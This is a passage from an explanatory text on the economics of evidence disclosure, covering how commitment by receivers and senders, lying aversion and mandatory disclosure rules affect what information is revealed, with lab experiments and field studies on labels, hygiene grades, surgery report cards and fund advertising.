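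Osun and Ozbay report that commitment, contrary to the theory, changed the outcome by raising the senders' overall reward and making the receivers' assessments more accurate. They attribute this to an aversion to lying, which leads some senders to show bad evidence even though it lowers their reward. A receiver who can commit in advance can design her rule to make use of that aversion.

The dean's problem can illustrate why commitment is valuable with such senders. Suppose hiding bad news bothers a professor as much as losing 15 in salary.

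Without commitment, the professor gains 20 by hiding bad news, which outweighs his discomfort, so he still hides it and the dean's loss is still 150. With commitment, the dean can pay 55 for silence and 40 for bad news. Hiding bad news then gains the professor only 15, so he is willing to show it. The dean underpays by 5 the half of professors who have no evidence and are worth 60, and overpays by 10 the quarter who have bad news and are worth 30. Her loss is therefore 0.5·5² + 0.25·10² = 37.5.

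The dean can now pay a professor who reveals bad news less than a silent one, because a professor who dislikes hiding things will disclose for a lower salary. She has to commit to her rule, because once she has seen the bad news, she would rather pay 30 than 40. The average salary in this example is 60 with or without commitment, so aversion to hiding explains the greater accuracy that Osun and Ozbay found but not the higher rewards.

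The truth-leaning senders of Hart and colleagues prefer to tell the truth only when doing so doesn't lower their payoff. If senders would give up some money to tell the truth, the value of commitment changes. Osun and Ozbay's result comes from a single simple game, but the deception-averse senders in the urn experiment make their explanation more plausible. The theorem may still be a good guide when the sender is a firm whose staff are used to presenting it in the best light.

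### What happens when the sender commits?

A sender can also commit in advance to what he will reveal in each case. If he cannot lie, he uses this power to tell the receiver less, whereas the receiver commits to how she will respond to evidence in the hope of drawing more of it out.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) studied the sender's power in an experiment with 384 students at New York University. A ball was drawn from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver won $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender won $2 if she guessed red. In half of the sessions, the sender could only reveal the true colour or say nothing.

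If the sender cannot commit to a disclosure rule, unraveling leads him to reveal a red ball, so the receiver infers blue from silence and is always right. If he can commit, he does better by announcing that he will stay silent about every red ball and about half of the blue ones. The two colours are then equally likely when he is silent, and the receiver, who is indifferent, may guess red. If she does, he wins two thirds of the time instead of one third. She is right two thirds of the time, the same as if she had ignored him and always guessed blue.

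Fréchette and colleagues varied the probability that the sender's announced plan determined his message, setting it at 20%, 80% or 100%. When the plan did not determine the message, he could secretly change it after seeing the ball. Again, a correlation measures how much a receiver who made no mistakes could learn from him.

| Chance that the announced plan applied | Predicted, if he could not lie | Observed, if he could not lie | Predicted, if he could lie | Observed, if he could lie |
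|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As theory predicts, commitment reduced how much senders conveyed when they could not lie and increased it when their claims could not be verified. But the reduction was only about a quarter of the predicted size. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "commitment blindness", in which senders behave as if nothing bound them. These senders reveal red balls when they could profit from a plan to hide them.

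Receivers took the plan into account when it was certain to apply, and mostly ignored it when it had only a 20% chance of applying. This is encouraging for receivers' own promises, which also depend on whether the other side can tell a binding promise from an empty one, although the experiment did not let receivers promise anything.

In theory, verifiable evidence conveys no more than unverifiable claims under full commitment, but in an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues it conveyed more than twice as much. They see this as a reason to make misreporting harder even where theory predicts no benefit.

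### Do firms disclose what they know?

Farina and colleagues cite two field studies that found more concealment than would occur under unraveling. Mathios (2000) studied nutrition labels on salad dressings, and Jin and Leslie (2003) studied restaurants' hygiene grade cards. Judging by the laboratory results, one reason may be that some customers don't think badly of a product with no label or a restaurant with no card.

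In such markets a duty to disclose is unlikely to discourage anyone from gathering information, because the maker of a salad dressing already knows what is in it and an inspector has already graded the restaurant. The duty mostly protects naive buyers. In the earlier example, if half the buyers are naive, sellers hide values below 1/3. A naive buyer's expected loss is then about 0.040, thirteen times a sceptical buyer's. If sellers obey a duty to disclose, both losses fall to zero.

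Compelling disclosure may help less when the evidence is imperfect. Farina and colleagues used their data on senders with a single ball to simulate a duty to show it. The simulated correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer was 0.32 without the duty. With the duty, it stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded as before and rose to 0.34 if they also learned to read the evidence correctly on average.

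The gain is small partly because senders knew the colour of the urn but could not prove it by showing a ball. Some deception-averse senders with an A hid it when the urn was yellow, so the choice to show or hide a ball gave receivers information that the ball itself did not. A duty to show the ball removes this signal. Compelling a sender to show evidence he already has can therefore deprive the receiver of some information if the sender knows more than the evidence proves. The simulated duty would have helped more if fewer senders had been deception-averse.

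Compelled disclosure can also change what firms do. Dranove and others (2003), cited by Farina and colleagues, found that public report cards on heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. A surgeon can improve his record by choosing easier patients. A food label carries a similar risk only if the maker can improve the label without improving the food.

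Requiring firms to disclose something also does little to stop them from choosing the most favorable results. Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds, and a rule requiring every advertisement to report one fund's results would not stop them. A regulator could instead name the funds a company must report, or require a summary of all of them. Farina and colleagues note that a summary loses information and that someone has to verify it.

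### Predictions that still need a test

These experiments don't test several results about the receiver's powers. In the Nottingham experiment, a fixed bar was the best rule, so the experiment could not show whether people benefit from random checks in problems such as the lawyer's two witnesses. None of the receivers committed to a test whose outcome the sender could not predict, as the receiver does in Lichtig and Mass's model. Testing Carroll and Egorov's scheme for learning two skills from one exam would also take a different experiment, because the scheme requires rewards that rise with the receiver's estimate.

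The most important prediction for disclosure laws is that a duty to disclose can stop senders from learning anything. In the earlier example where learning the value costs 0.1, a sender with no duty to disclose learns as long as he would be paid less than about 0.55 for staying silent. Even an entirely naive receiver would pay a silent sender only 0.5, so the prediction should hold even if receivers are naive.

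A sender's honesty might discourage him from learning, just as a duty to disclose would. A sender who would always feel bound to show what he found gets 0.5 on average from learning, minus the 0.1 it costs, so he learns only if silence would bring him less than 0.4. If receivers would pay a silent sender more than that, he prefers not to know. The harm that economists attribute to compulsion could therefore also occur without it, in markets where sellers are honest and buyers are trusting.
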